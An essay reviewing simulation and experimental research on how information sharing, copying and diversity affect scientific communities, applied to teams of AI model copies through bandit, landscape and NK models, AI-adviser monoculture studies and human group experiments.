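When agents share opinions, it matters which opinions they share. *Can Network Models of Science Do Without Pluralist Agents?* (Hallgren, Hyland and Albarracin, 2026) compares pluralists, who keep several rival theories in mind, with monists, who fit everything they hear into a single model. A pluralist has a probability for each theory and a separate set of predictions for what would happen if that theory were true. The simulation used the phlogiston theory, which predicts that a burning solid loses mass, and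 the oxygen theory, which predicts that it gains mass.

When the evidence changed to favor oxygen, the pluralists were uncertain for a while and then switched theories. The monists adjusted their numerical estimates but had no alternative explanation to switch to. In another experiment, eight pluralists could see how much gas a burning substance took up, and eight others could see how its mass changed. When they shared only what each theory predicted, the first group favored phlogiston and the second favored oxygen. When they also shared how strongly they favored each theory, both groups came to favor oxygen.

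A group of agents may exchange predictions constantly without changing each other's minds about which theory is right. Hallgren and colleagues conclude that an AI system meant to help science should be able to hold several theories at once and communicate its confidence in each. This requirement is sensible, but their experiments supply both theories in advance and fix what each agent observes. No agent can stop testing a theory, so the experiments don't show whether agents that hold several theories would avoid premature consensus in a bandit problem.

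### When apparent success misleads

In the bandit model, data can mislead only by bad luck. *Nothing Deceives Like Success* (Louis and Dubova, 2026) removes that assumption in 2,301 simulations. The simulated scientists choose where to sample an artificial world and fit a theory to what they find. Each theory is a small neural network, and scientists whose theories fit poorly copy parts of their colleagues' theories. The simulations vary how strongly scientists prefer to copy the theories that look most successful.

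A theory's apparent success was how well it fitted the data collected by the scientist who held it, and its actual success was how well it predicted new samples from the same world. The scientists overestimated their theories under every copying rule, and more so when they favored apparently successful theories. Favoring these theories removed bad explanations efficiently, but the community considered fewer alternatives and missed better ones. The gap between apparent and actual success grew with the complexity of the world. When scientists adjusted their copying habits to maximize apparent success, their actual success declined.

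A leaderboard that every agent reads encourages this kind of copying. It should do less damage where a scoring service tests each method on data the agents haven't seen, because a method's apparent success is then closer to its actual success. Open-ended inquiry often has no such test, so the agents would copy whatever best explains the data they chose to collect.

### Acting differently on the same information

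Nakajima (2026), in *The Shared Discovery Paradox*, uses a one-step search to separate shared beliefs from shared actions. One of sixteen boxes contains a prize, and each of eight searchers gets a clue that names the right box 20% of the time. If each searcher follows their own clue, at least one finds the prize 83% of the time. If they pool their clues and all open the likeliest box, they find it only 38% of the time, although this pooled guess is nearly twice as accurate as a single clue. If a coordinator sends them to the eight likeliest boxes, one each, they find it 86% of the time. Even if they opened eight different boxes at random, they would find it 50% of the time.

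Pooling the clues thus improves the search if the searchers then spread out. A compromise in which some follow the group and the rest follow their own clues doesn't help. The most likely box is always one that somebody's clue points to, so somebody would open it anyway. Each searcher who joins the group therefore adds nothing and gives up a box that perhaps nobody else would open. The first to join lowers the chance of success by about four percentage points.

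Nakajima also replaces the coordinator with a prize. If the finders share the prize equally, self-interested searchers who know all the clues spread out only partly and succeed about 60% of the time. If only a sole finder wins the prize, the searchers cover the eight most likely boxes whenever each has settled on a box and none would gain by switching.

Copies of one model may not have independent clues. If all eight searchers were repeating the same hidden source, following their own clues would send them all to one box, and they would succeed 20% of the time. Nakajima finds that the more the searchers copy a common source, the more a coordinator helps. But the example has only one round, so it can't show whether the searchers would abandon a good approach after bad results.

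### Why copies that share everything are one learner

In Zollman's simulations, the initial diversity comes from random beliefs. The chance that ten researchers all start out against the new method is 1 in 1,024. If ten copies of one model all start with the same random belief, that chance is 1 in 2, and if they do start out against the new method, none of them ever tries it.

Sharing results doesn't create differences between such copies. If they begin a round with identical beliefs and follow the same rule for choosing a method, including how to break ties, they all choose the same method. Each copy then sees all the results and uses Bayes's rule to multiply the same odds by the same factor. They therefore begin the next round with identical beliefs, and the same holds for every later round. If there are N copies and each runs n trials per round, the population behaves exactly like one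 researcher who runs N × n trials per round.

Real copies of a language model don't update this exactly, and random sampling will make some of them choose differently. Still, by this argument, a population of copies that shares everything gains more data but no variety of opinion.

Suppose the old method works 50% of the time and the new one 51%. Ten copies with no initial preference each begin by trying the new method 100 times, and drop it if the results they have seen include fewer successes than failures. If they pool their results, they have 1,000 trials, with an expected 510 successes and a standard deviation of about 16. There is about a 25% chance that they see fewer than 500 successes and all drop the better method after one round.

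If the ten researchers work in isolation, each has only 100 trials and drops the new method with a probability of about 0.38. Each is less reliable alone, but their errors are independent, so the chance that all ten drop the method in the first round is 0.38¹⁰, which is less than 1 in 10,000.

A hundred copies that pool their results have 10,000 trials in the first round, and their chance of dropping the new method is only about 0.02. The calculation can also cover later rounds, with each copy that still uses the new method running another 100 trials per round.

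| Arrangement | All drop the better method after one round | All drop it eventually |
|---|---|---|
| One copy alone | 0.38 | 0.73 |
| Ten copies, results pooled | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| Ten copies in isolation | under 0.0001 | 0.04 |
| A hundred copies, results pooled | 0.02 | 0.02 |

The hundred copies are safer only because they finish all 10,000 trials before any of them reconsiders. Ten copies that each ran 1,000 trials before looking at the total would face the same 0.02 risk at that point. But if copies take turns, and each reads the full record before running a single trial, one early failure is enough to end the search. The population then eventually drops the better method with a probability of 0.49/0.51, or 96%, however many copies there are. Instant sharing is therefore dangerous if agents also act on each result instantly. Agreeing on a minimum amount of data, one of the remedies that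 Rosenstock and colleagues suggest, would have little downside here.

In *Bandit Social Learning*, Banihashem, Hajiaghayi and colleagues (2023) prove a more general result for people who arrive one after another, see the results of every earlier choice and choose whatever looks best. The chance that all but a few of them choose the worse option does not shrink toward zero as more people arrive, even if they are pessimistic about uncertain options. A small proportion of optimists helps, because optimists judge each option by the high end of the range the data allow, and that range is widest for options with few trials.

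*Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes* (2026) considers people who explore within a short burst of activity but are short-sighted over longer periods, and treats each new burst as a new agent. AI agents that start every round in a fresh session may be in a similar position. They can explore within a session, but unless their notes include an instruction to do so, they have no reason to return to a method they abandoned in an earlier session.

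### Isolation, or one copy that keeps testing

When the ten copies work in isolation, about seven of them eventually end up with the old, worse method, but almost never all ten. When they pool their results, an average of fewer than four end up with it, although in any one run it is either all ten or none. Isolation therefore makes it more likely that at least one copy keeps the better method, but fewer copies keep it on average.

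To benefit, the copies have to share their results eventually, but pooling after one round of isolation achieves nothing, since the pooled results are the same 1,000 trials and the risk is still 0.25. The copies have to stay apart long enough for the luckier ones to collect evidence that outweighs everyone else's bad results. If they do, the whole team ends up with the better method unless all ten have dropped it, and the chance of that is 4% instead of 37%. In the meantime, the copies that went back to the old method lose about one success in every hundred trials.

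Assigning one copy to keep testing takes fewer resources. Suppose all ten share everything, but one has instructions to run 100 trials of the new method in every round, regardless of the evidence. The risk of a bad first round is still 0.25, but the mistake is no longer permanent. After a bad first round, the tester needs about a dozen more rounds on average to bring the pooled record back to at least as many successes as failures, and the other nine then return to the new method.

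If the new method were worse, with a 49% success rate, keeping one copy on it as a tester would lose about one success per round. Without a tester, ten copies that wrongly dropped the better method would lose about ten successes per round for as long as they worked. The tester would have to ignore its own opinion, which is identical to everyone else's, and someone would have to decide when it had tested enough. With dozens of rival methods, a permanent tester for each would occupy the whole team.

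### A bias that all the copies share

Stubbornness doesn't protect copies the way it protected the seven researchers, who were stubborn about different things. If every copy starts with the same strong belief in the new method, the team will test it thoroughly, but if they all think it has a 49% chance of being better, none of them will try it, and a thousand copies would do no better than ten. To get any evidence about the new method, a designer would have to assign at least one copy to test it, even though no copy would choose to.

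Even a tester can't correct a fault in how all the copies read their results. Suppose they use a scoring program that records one in twenty of the new method's successes as a failure. The method still works 51% of the time, but its recorded success rate is about 48.5%. Ten copies that pool their results now drop it after one round with a probability of 0.83, and a hundred copies do so with a probability of 0.999. The larger team is also far more confident. Adding copies reduces the influence of chance, but it makes the team nearly certain of the wrong conclusion when all the copies share a bias. A tester that uses the same program only adds evidence for that conclusion. Someone would have to score the results another way to discover the error.

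## Models of search among many possible approaches

In the bandit model, researchers know from the start which methods exist and only have to find out which is better. Most fields have thousands of possible approaches, most of them untried. A landscape model represents each approach as a point on a map, with similar approaches close together, and its scientific value as the height at that point. Researchers can learn a point's height only by trying that approach or hearing from someone who has.

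A researcher who only moves uphill eventually reaches a summit, but it may not be the highest one. Any lower summit is a local optimum, an approach that no small change improves although a better one exists elsewhere. A community can settle on a local optimum even if all its measurements are accurate, so premature consensus in these models doesn't require the bad luck that misled Zollman's researchers.

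### Followers and mavericks

In *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, Weisberg and Muldoon (2009) simulated scientists on a grid of 10,201 approaches. Each approach combines a research question, instruments, a way of analyzing data and background theories. Most of the grid is a flat plain where research yields nothing of interest, but two hills represent approaches that yield significant results. The scientists start on the plain and follow one of three rules. Controls ignore everyone else and climb when they find a slope. Followers move to the best neighboring approach that someone has already tried. Mavericks prefer neighboring approaches that nobody has tried.

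The mavericks did far better than the others. A population of 400 mavericks tried 90% of the worthwhile approaches within 200 steps, while 400 followers tried only 17% in 1,000 steps. Adding ten mavericks to the 400 followers raised that share to 28%. Adding ten to 100 followers produced a smaller gain, so Weisberg and Muldoon inferred that the mavericks were helping followers who had become stuck. They also assumed that mavericks need more resources, since they can't borrow colleagues' techniques and equipment. On that assumption, they concluded that the best community has many followers and a few mavericks.

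Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015), in *Epistemic Landscapes, Optimal Search, and the Division of Cognitive Labor*, found that programming errors had produced much of this result. One clue was that ten agents who wandered at random until they met a hill found both summits about 24 times as fast as the controls. The code made controls on the plain stand still 98% of the time. Followers should have moved only to visited neighbors that were better than their current position, but the code also let them move to equally good ones. A lone follower on the flat plain therefore took one step and then moved back and forth between the same two points forever, since each was a visited neighbor of equal value.

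Correcting the errors changed the ranking. The table shows how often ten scientists of each type found both summits and how many steps they needed on average when they did.

| Rule | Found both, original | Steps, original | Found both, corrected | Steps, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | 95% | 6,075 | 100% | 107 |
| Followers | 0% | – | 79% | 123 |
| Mavericks | 99% | 80 | 75% | 121 |

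The mavericks also did worse in the new simulations, although Alexander and colleagues found no error in the mavericks' rule. In groups of 100, the controls had tried 67% of the worthwhile approaches after 200 steps, the mavericks 37% and the followers 23%. Mavericks also no longer helped followers. The followers in a group of 100 tried 23% of the worthwhile approaches on their own and 21% when 50 mavericks joined them, so any gain in a mixed group came from the mavericks' own discoveries.

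Alexander and colleagues also separate two meanings of "division of cognitive labor". Scientists may work on different approaches, or they may choose approaches in different ways. A community can have the first without the second. They showed this by simulating a swarm in which everyone follows the same rule of turning away from any colleague who comes too close. A hundred such scientists typically found both summits in 37 steps, compared with 54 for the mavericks. In the swarm, a scientist on a hill also occasionally guessed the direction of the summit, which helped.

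This is encouraging for copies of one model, which could all follow the same instruction to keep their distance. But the rule requires a measure of how similar two approaches are. Counting squares works on a grid, but with real research proposals somebody has to decide whether a new training method is a different approach or a variation on an old one. If the copies make that judgment, they may all make the same mistakes.

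### Explorers and extractors

Followers waste effort partly because they repeat approaches that others have already tried, and in this model nobody learns anything from the repetition. Thoma (2013), in *Explorers, Extractors, and the Benefits of Diversity in Science*, considers this an implausible picture of cautious scientists, who like to do work similar to their colleagues' but rarely repeat it exactly. In her version, nobody repeats an approach if an untried one is within reach. Explorers move as far as they can from what others have done, and extractors choose the untried approach closest to the best discovery they know of.

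Whether a mixture helps depends on how far the scientists can see and move. If they can only see and move to adjacent points, explorers alone do best for most of the search, because in a mixed group the explorers leave trails of used approaches that extractors can't cross. If everyone can see and move ten squares, a mixture is clearly better, because the explorers find the hills and the extractors then work through them thoroughly. In that case, after 50 rounds, a group of 40 scientists with 40% explorers had discovered 42% of the total value on the map, compared with 25% for extractors alone and 20% for explorers alone.

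Thoma also let everyone see and move across the entire map, and all the groups did worse. After 300 rounds the best mixture had found 79% of the value, whereas the groups with a range of ten had found nearly all of it. Extractors who can see the best discovery on the whole map all go to the same hill and neglect the other. AI agents are in much the same position when a leaderboard ranks every method. Thoma's result suggests showing each agent a fairly wide range of work similar to its own, but not all the work. However, her map has only two hills, and the best range would presumably vary with the problem.

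At these middle ranges, explorers discover less per move than extractors do, so scientists who care only about their own discoveries have little reason to explore. Thoma suggests that the extra prestige of novel work makes up the difference. A designer of AI agents can assign some agents to explore and judge those explorers by what the whole team finds.

In *Value of cognitive diversity in science*, Pöyhönen (2016) extended the landscape model and found that diversity and learning from others help only if the problem is hard enough. The Zollman effect has a similar limit.

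### Choices that depend on each other

A landscape with two smooth hills is easy to climb, but Alexander and colleagues argue that real research has many more local optima, because the value of each part of an approach depends on the other parts. The NK model, which Stuart Kauffman and other biologists developed to study evolution, represents this dependence. An approach consists of N yes-or-no choices, and each choice makes a contribution that depends on that choice and on K others. A table gives the contribution for every combination of those choices, usually as a random number between 0 and 1. The score of the approach is the average of the N contributions. With 20 choices, there are 2²⁰, or about a million, possible approaches.

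Suppose a laboratory making a catalyst must choose copper or nickel, low or high heat, and water or alcohol as the solvent. There are three choices, so N is 3. Let K be 1, so that the effect of each choice depends on one other: the effect of the metal depends on the heat, that of the heat on the metal, and that of the solvent on the heat.

| Approach | Metal | Heat | Solvent | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
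| Copper, low, water | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Copper, low, alcohol | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Copper, high, water | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Copper, high, alcohol | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Nickel, low, water | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Nickel, low, alcohol | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Nickel, high, water | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Nickel, high, alcohol | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

A laboratory using copper, low heat and water scores 0.6. Changing the metal, the heat or the solvent alone lowers its score, so if it makes one change at a time and keeps only improvements, it will never leave this approach. It would have to change the metal and the heat together to find a better one. If K were 0, each choice would have a better option regardless of the others, and changing one thing at a time would always lead to the best approach. As K rises, such local optima become more common.

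In 2007, David Lazer and Allan Friedman used the NK model to study how fast a community should share solutions. Their agents alternated between trying small changes and copying a more successful neighbor. The agents did better at first but worse in the end when they copied more often or when their network spread solutions faster. A later experiment with human participants, by Winter Mason and Duncan Watts, found the opposite.

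The catalyst example shows how copying can do this. Suppose one laboratory starts with copper, low heat and water (score 0.6), a second with copper, high heat and alcohol (0.5), and a third with nickel, low heat and water (0.4). If the other two immediately copy the first, all three are stuck at 0.6. If they work alone for a while, the second will discover that changing its metal to nickel raises its score to 0.9, and the others can then copy that. Quick copying fails here, even though nobody misreads any data, because the second laboratory abandons the second-best starting approach, which was one step from the best approach.

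Another drawback of copying only part of an approach is that a change that helps one laboratory can hurt another. Switching to high heat raises the third laboratory's score from 0.4 to 0.7 but lowers the first laboratory's from 0.6 to 0.3. Alexander and colleagues simulated agents who adopted any single change that had worked for someone else. On random NK landscapes, this copying made almost no difference to their final scores. On landscapes where similar approaches have similar values, it helped considerably. With 96 choices that each depended on four others, agents who learned from each other needed about 280 steps on average, and those who didn't needed nearly 1,000.

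People can also combine their ideas instead of copying each other's. In the model from *Copy or collaborate?* (2025), sparse networks do better when agents mostly copy, and dense networks do better when agents mostly collaborate, using their different perspectives to reach solutions that none would find alone. Agents in a dense network can get the benefits of both by collaborating first and copying later. Copies of one AI model, however, may have few different perspectives to combine.

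### When a diverse group beats the ablest

Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, proved a theorem about such combinations. Each solver in it has a fixed way of searching, which takes it from any starting point to some stopping point. A group works as a relay in which each member starts where another stopped, until nobody can improve the result. The theorem has these premises:

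- No solver ever makes a solution worse.
- No solver reaches the best solution from every starting point.
- For every solution except the best, at least one possible solver can improve it.
- One type of solver has a higher average score than every other type.

The theorem concerns a very large pool of solvers drawn at random, where every type has some chance of appearing. It compares a group of the best individual solvers in the pool with a randomly chosen group of the same size. If the pool and the groups are large enough, the random group does better. This is because the pool contains so many copies of the best type that they fill the entire group of best solvers, and they all get stuck in the same places. The random group almost certainly includes someone who can continue from each of those places.

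In the catalyst landscape, for example, solver A checks every change to a single variable, makes the best one, and repeats this until no such change raises the score. Its final score averages 0.83 over the eight starting points. Solver B can only change the metal and heat together, and averages 0.63. Ten copies of A still get stuck at 0.6 from two of the starting points. One A and one B working together reach 0.9 from all eight, because B can leave the point where A gets stuck and A can continue improving from there.

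The mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?*, objects that the argument is fundamentally flawed and misuses mathematics, mainly because its premises almost contain its conclusion. The theorem assumes that the best solver sometimes fails and that someone can always improve on a failure, so a large enough group containing every type of solver must beat a group of copies of the best one. It doesn't specify how much ability a team should give up for a given amount of variety. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, a replication, examined the simulations that accompany the theorem and concluded that they can't answer this either. Diversity may sometimes beat ability, but these models are not reliable evidence of when it does.

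Thompson's objection seems right about universities and companies, where the best ten people are not duplicates of one person. Ten copies of the best available AI model come much closer to what the theorem describes. Unlike the theorem's solvers, though, two copies can reach different solutions from the same starting point because of random sampling. The third premise is also doubtful for AI, since every existing model may get stuck in the same place on some hard problems, and mixing models wouldn't help with those.

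### Researchers who share an AI adviser

In 2024 the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist M. J. Crockett warned that AI tools could create scientific monocultures. They distinguished a monoculture of knowers, in which scientists have similar standpoints, from a monoculture of knowing, in which scientists investigate in similar ways, for instance because everyone favors questions that an AI tool can handle. Researchers may then have what Messeri and Crockett call an illusion of exploratory breadth, believing they are searching the whole field while they converge on the part that suits the tool.

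Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin (2026), in *Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science*, tested the warning about ways of knowing in an NK model. In their example, teams developing a drug for a neglected disease must make choices such as how to screen molecules, which animals to test and how to involve patients. One hundred simulated researchers face 20 such choices, each of which depends on five or nine others. An AI can advise on only ten of the choices, such as those about data analysis.

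Each researcher starts with random choices and has a specialty of 5, 10 or 15 choices that they can change without help. In each round, with a probability of 10% or 20%, a researcher looks at their most successful contact and copies that person's entire approach if it is better. Otherwise, they either ask the AI or try changing one choice within their specialty. The AI's share of these remaining rounds ranges from 12.5% to 87.5%. Researchers keep only changes that improve their score, but a failed attempt still uses up the round.

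Fazelpour and colleagues also varied how separate the two halves of the problem were. They measured this by the proportion of dependencies that stay within one half, counting each choice's dependence on itself. If every choice depends on itself and nine others, a value of 0.8 means on average eight of these ten are in the same half as the choice itself. At 1, the halves are separate problems. They ran each combination of settings 1,000 times and compared the results with those of otherwise identical communities without AI.

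The simplest AI advised every researcher to copy the ten AI-related choices of whoever currently had the highest score. This reduced the variety of approaches by 25% on average. Variety here means the number of choices on which two researchers differed, averaged over all pairs and summed over the run, so it reflects both how much the researchers differed and for how long.

Losing variety didn't always do harm. When the proportion was 0.8 or higher and researchers used the AI at low to moderate rates, communities with AI ended up with better approaches than those without. When it was 0.7 or lower, the AI made little difference at best and did harm at high rates of use. Uniform advice brought large early gains whatever the researchers' specialties, but the final result depended on how many choices they could change by themselves. A small gain remained if they could change only five, but the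 early gains often turned into losses if they could change 15, because these researchers would have found better approaches on their own if the advice hadn't drawn them together so soon.

Fazelpour and colleagues identify two ways uniform advice does harm. Researchers who accept it converge on the best approach found so far, as Lazer and Friedman's agents did, and those who reject it waste a round in which they could have explored. In the catalyst example, suppose the AI advises on heat and solvent but not on the metal, and the best laboratory uses nickel, high heat and alcohol. The AI advises a laboratory using copper, low heat and water to switch to high heat and alcohol. The laboratory refuses because the switch would lower its score from 0.6 to 0.5, and it will get the same useless advice the next time it asks.

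### Random advice and personal advice

One proposed remedy is to randomize the advice, so that the AI recommends the choices of a researcher picked at random from the top tenth, rather than always those of the best researcher. Another is to personalize it, so that the AI examines the user's approach and recommends whichever single change, among the ten choices it covers, would raise the user's score the most.

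Suppose the best laboratory so far uses copper, low heat and water, and another, which scores 0.3, uses nickel, low heat and alcohol. The second laboratory would switch to water under uniform advice, raising its score to 0.4, but to high heat under personal advice, raising its score to 0.9. Randomizing among the top laboratories might produce the right suggestion by luck, but it ignores the second laboratory's use of nickel.

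The simulations followed this pattern.

| Advice | Halves nearly separate | Halves closely linked | Variety of approaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same for everyone | Gains at low to moderate use | Little effect, harm at high use | Lower in all settings |
| Random among the top tenth | Gains, even at high use if fully separate | No gain, harm at high use | Lower in all settings |
| Fitted to each user | Gains, but smaller if fully separate | Substantial gains | Same or slightly higher at low use |

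Random advice was slightly better than personal advice when the halves were completely separate, because someone else's good choices for one half then worked equally well for everybody. Personal advice also had two weaknesses in this case. It led researchers to the nearest local optimum by always recommending the best single change, and it didn't help with the other half of the problem. Recommending the best two changes at once reduced the first weakness. The second was smaller when the researchers specialized mainly in the choices that the AI didn't cover.

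Unlike uniform advice, personal advice is tailored to the user, changes one choice instead of ten, and can suggest something nobody is doing. To find out which of these differences mattered, Fazelpour and colleagues tried an AI that still copied all ten choices from an existing researcher but picked the researcher whose choices would work best for the user. This AI also did much better than uniform advice, so tailoring accounts for much of personal advice's advantage.

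The personal AI in these simulations has an unrealistic advantage, because its recommendations are based on the exact effect of every change on the user's score. A version that sometimes recommended a random change did slightly worse but showed the same pattern. Simulated researchers also recognize and reject bad advice immediately, whereas real users might not notice for years that advice was wrong. Fazelpour and colleagues warn that personalization may also reinforce people's existing biases, which the model can't represent because its researchers have no beliefs. They say their results shouldn't be read as an endorsement of personalization.

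*Epistemic Monocultures and the Effect of AI Personalization*, an earlier conference version by O'Brien, Fazelpour and colleagues (2025), was less favorable to personalized advice. Its AI covered only four of the 20 choices but tested all 16 combinations of them for each user. The community did best when researchers used the AI in a quarter of the rounds in which it was available. When they used it in three-quarters of those rounds, the community progressed quickly at first and then settled on an inferior approach. By then the AI had no new suggestions, but researchers kept consulting it instead of exploring.

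At this higher rate, a community did better when only half its researchers had access to the AI than when all or none of them did. Those with access made quick gains, which spread through copying, while the others kept exploring. O'Brien and colleagues assigned access at random, but note that in reality large, well-connected institutions may get it first. On a much more rugged landscape, frequent use of the personal AI became helpful again.

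### From a common adviser to a population of AI researchers

The AI in these simulations advises human researchers but does no research itself. The uniform version only passes on what the most successful researcher is doing. The simulations therefore show what happens when a varied community shares one adviser, not how a population made up entirely of AI would behave.

The simulated researchers start from random points and have different specialties, and a population of copies would lack both sources of variety. Copies with identical instructions may start near the same point and can all attempt the same changes. If ten copies all begin with copper, low heat and water and change one thing at a time, none will ever leave that combination. If they begin with copper, high heat and water (0.3), any single change is an improvement, so random sampling may take them in different directions, and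 some will reach 0.9. Assigning the copies different directions could restore more of the missing variety.

Copies of a capable model also differ from the simulated specialists because each copy can work on nearly all parts of a problem. In the simulations, communities with broad specialties lost the most from uniform advice. If the same holds for copies, copies of a stronger model would gain less from a shared leaderboard and could lose more by converging on its top entry.

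All of these landscapes are also fixed before the search begins. The modeler lists every possible approach and assigns it a height, and agents who reach an approach immediately agree on its height. In open-ended inquiry, researchers may think of an approach that nobody had considered, or come to value one that previously looked worthless.

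## Evidence from human groups and from the record of science

People copy each other less predictably than simulated agents, which copy exactly as programmed, and whether fast communication hurts a group depends a good deal on how its members copy. In a 2012 experiment, Winter Mason and Duncan Watts tested Lazer and Friedman's prediction that groups facing a hard problem do better in the end if solutions spread slowly. They had groups of 16 people search a hidden map for the point with the highest payoff.

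### Sixteen players and a hidden map

In an experiment by Mason and Watts, each player picked a point on a map in each of 15 rounds and learned its payoff. Players also saw the picks and payoffs of three others, their neighbors. The payoffs had one highest peak and some lower ones, so a group could easily settle on a lower peak. Mason and Watts arranged the players in eight different networks. Everyone had exactly three neighbors in each network, so the networks differed mainly in how many links information had to cross between players. Two players were 2.2 links apart on average in the most compact network and 3.9 in the most stretched-out one.

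Groups in the compact networks earned more, even though the maps had the features that were supposed to favor slow communication. He, Kuhlman and Deng (2026), in *Collaborative Spatial Learning with Multi-LLM Agents in Networked Social Experiments*, reanalyzed 232 of these games before giving a similar task to AI agents. The payoff per pick was about 4.7 points lower for each extra link of average distance in the network. If every game counts as separate evidence, a trend this strong would appear by chance about 1% of the time. But there were only eight networks, and comparing their eight averages raises that figure to about 8%. The experiment is therefore better evidence against Lazer and Friedman's prediction, at least for this task, than it is for a general advantage of compact networks.

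Mason and Watts argued that people copied their neighbors only partially and imprecisely, which preserved enough variety for fast communication to help. The reanalysis fits this explanation. About 54% of the players' picks landed within three squares of a neighbor's previous pick, on a map roughly 100 squares wide. The average distance between players fell from 43 squares in the first round to 10 in the last, so they never all gathered at one point.

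Imprecise copying is quite a good way to search a map like this. Someone who lands three squares from a colleague's good spot probably gets a similar payoff, and also learns whether payoffs are higher or lower there. AI agents that share code lose this accidental benefit because they can copy a colleague's method perfectly with almost no effort.

### Two lines of discovery

A player stuck on a low peak could also jump to any other point on the map in the next round. In *Partial connectivity increases cultural accumulation within groups*, Derex and Boyd (2016) think this explains why Mason and Watts's compact groups did so well. Technology usually develops differently, because many inventions require earlier ones. A bench vise, for example, combines a screw with a lever.

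In one experiment, 144 students in Montpellier tried to develop a remedy for an imaginary virus by mixing three ingredients at a time. They started with six ingredients, which allowed 56 mixtures. One mixture produced a new ingredient that began line A, and another produced one that began line B. Each new ingredient made better remedies possible, and the best of these gave the player the next ingredient in the line. Neither line could advance past its third ingredient without the third ingredient of the other.

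The students worked in groups of six for 72 trials. In 12 fully connected groups, everyone saw everyone else's remedies after each trial. Another 12 groups were each split into three pairs, and for the first 36 trials the members of a pair saw only each other's remedies. After that, individuals occasionally visited another pair for three trials and then returned to their own.

Half of the fully connected groups completed line A and a third completed line B, but none completed both. Seven of the 12 partly connected groups completed both lines, and all seven then combined them. The fully connected groups were ahead at first. When one member found a useful ingredient, the others usually adopted it within two trials, and from then on the other line looked like a step backwards. On average, the fully connected groups produced their best remedy after only 35 trials.

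In two of the five partly connected groups that failed, the pairs started on different lines, but they learned from visits that one line was scoring better, and the whole group moved to it before anyone had finished the other. In the other three, all the pairs had happened to follow the same line, so they had nothing to combine.

That is about what chance would produce, because three pairs picking between two lines at random all pick the same one a quarter of the time. If each of three pairs of copies had a 90% chance of picking line A, all three would pick it 73% of the time. Separating copies therefore won't help much unless they also have assigned directions or some other reason to start differently.

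Derex and Boyd designed the game so that progress required both lines, and we can't tell from the experiment how often real research requires combining separate lines. They also warn that learning from others was unusually easy in the game. Outside the laboratory, small isolated groups invent things more slowly and may lose skills they already had, so an intermediate level of contact is probably best.

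### Breaks in contact

In *How intermittent breaks in interaction improve collective intelligence*, Bernstein, Shore and Lazer (2018) varied how often people saw each other's work. Groups of three looked for the shortest route through 25 cities on a map, over 17 rounds of up to 50 seconds each. In some groups, members saw each other's latest routes every round, in some every third round, and in some never.

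| Contact | Found the shortest route | Different routes tried per group | Found it when players could reload their best route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every round | 33.3% | 21.4 | 39.1% |
| Every third round | 48.3% | 27.5 | 39.3% |
| Never | 44.1% | 30.5 | 38.1% |

The difference between 48.3% and 44.1% could easily be chance, so people in occasional contact found the best route about as often as people working alone. Their average route was as good as that of people in constant contact, and clearly better than that of people working alone.

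Groups in constant contact often came close to the answer and then stopped exploring. Their players had a route with only two or three wrong stretches in 18.5% of rounds, but improved on it just 2.9% of the time. Players with occasional contact were that close in 10.6% of rounds and improved 8.9% of the time. Even the player with the best route in the group tended to improve when contact resumed. The other players' routes were worse overall but contained correct stretches that the best route lacked.

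In a second set of trials, players could reload their own best route with one click. This improved the average route, but players tried 20% to 29% fewer different routes, and the advantage of occasional contact disappeared. An AI agent that starts each session from its best saved code is in a similar position. If the comparison holds, scheduled breaks in contact between agents may achieve little unless the agents also try something new during them.

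Bernstein and colleagues don't expect breaks to help with every problem. If a problem is simple enough to solve by steady improvement, people have little need to explore. If it is so irregular that two similar solutions can have completely different values, borrowing part of a colleague's solution is useless.

### Which problems reward less contact

Whether a well-connected network helps a group also depends on how its members choose what to copy. In the model in *Social learning strategies modify the effect of network structure on group performance* (Barkoczi and Galesic, 2016), well-connected networks outperform poorly connected ones when agents copy the most common solution among their contacts, but the reverse is true when agents copy the contact with the highest payoff.

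*Impact of network structure on collective learning*, by Devon Brackbill and Damon Centola, supports the second half of this. They ran 16 competitions in which groups of data scientists worked on statistical modeling problems and could adopt a colleague's solution only if it was better than their own. In every competition, the groups whose networks spread information slowly did better on both their best solution and their average one. Of all these experiments, this one is the closest to an automated research team with a leaderboard, which also directs everyone to the highest score.

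Slow communication therefore seems to help most when people copy the top performer accurately, when they lose a lot by leaving an established line of work, and when good solutions combine parts of several others. Much research on AI systems has all these features. Mason and Watts's map, by contrast, was smooth enough for rough copies to be useful, and a player lost at most one round by leaving a bad spot.

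The measure of success also matters. Mason and Watts totaled everyone's earnings across all rounds, so a group scored higher if it spread a decent solution early. A research team can usually tolerate many poor attempts if one attempt is excellent, since everyone can adopt it afterwards. For such a team, how often a group found the shortest route is a better guide than its average route length.

Because these were controlled experiments, differences in contact very likely caused the differences in results. But the games were short, and each had an exact score that the players had no reason to question. Luck didn't affect the scores on the hidden map, in the remedy game or in the route task. These experiments therefore test the landscape models but leave the Zollman effect, which depends on unlucky results, largely untested.

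### The bacterial explanation of ulcers

Zollman's best-known example of the effect is research on peptic ulcers, which are sores in the lining of the stomach or the upper intestine. Šešelja and Straßer summarize the usual history in *Heuristic Reevaluation of the Bacterial Hypothesis of Peptic Ulcer Disease in the 1950s*. From the late nineteenth century, researchers investigated two possible causes, stomach acid and bacteria, and neither explanation had won by the early 1950s. In 1954 the American gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported finding no bacteria living in stomach tissue from more than a thousand patients. Interest in bacteria then collapsed and revived only in the early 1980s, when Robin Warren and Barry Marshall in Australia identified *Helicobacter pylori*, the main cause of the disease.

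On Zollman's reading, everyone behaved reasonably. Palmer's study was large, the whole profession heard about it, and researchers turned to the explanation that looked better, so nobody produced the evidence that would have exposed the mistake. If fewer people had heard of the study, or if some had been more stubborn, somebody might have found the bacterium decades earlier.

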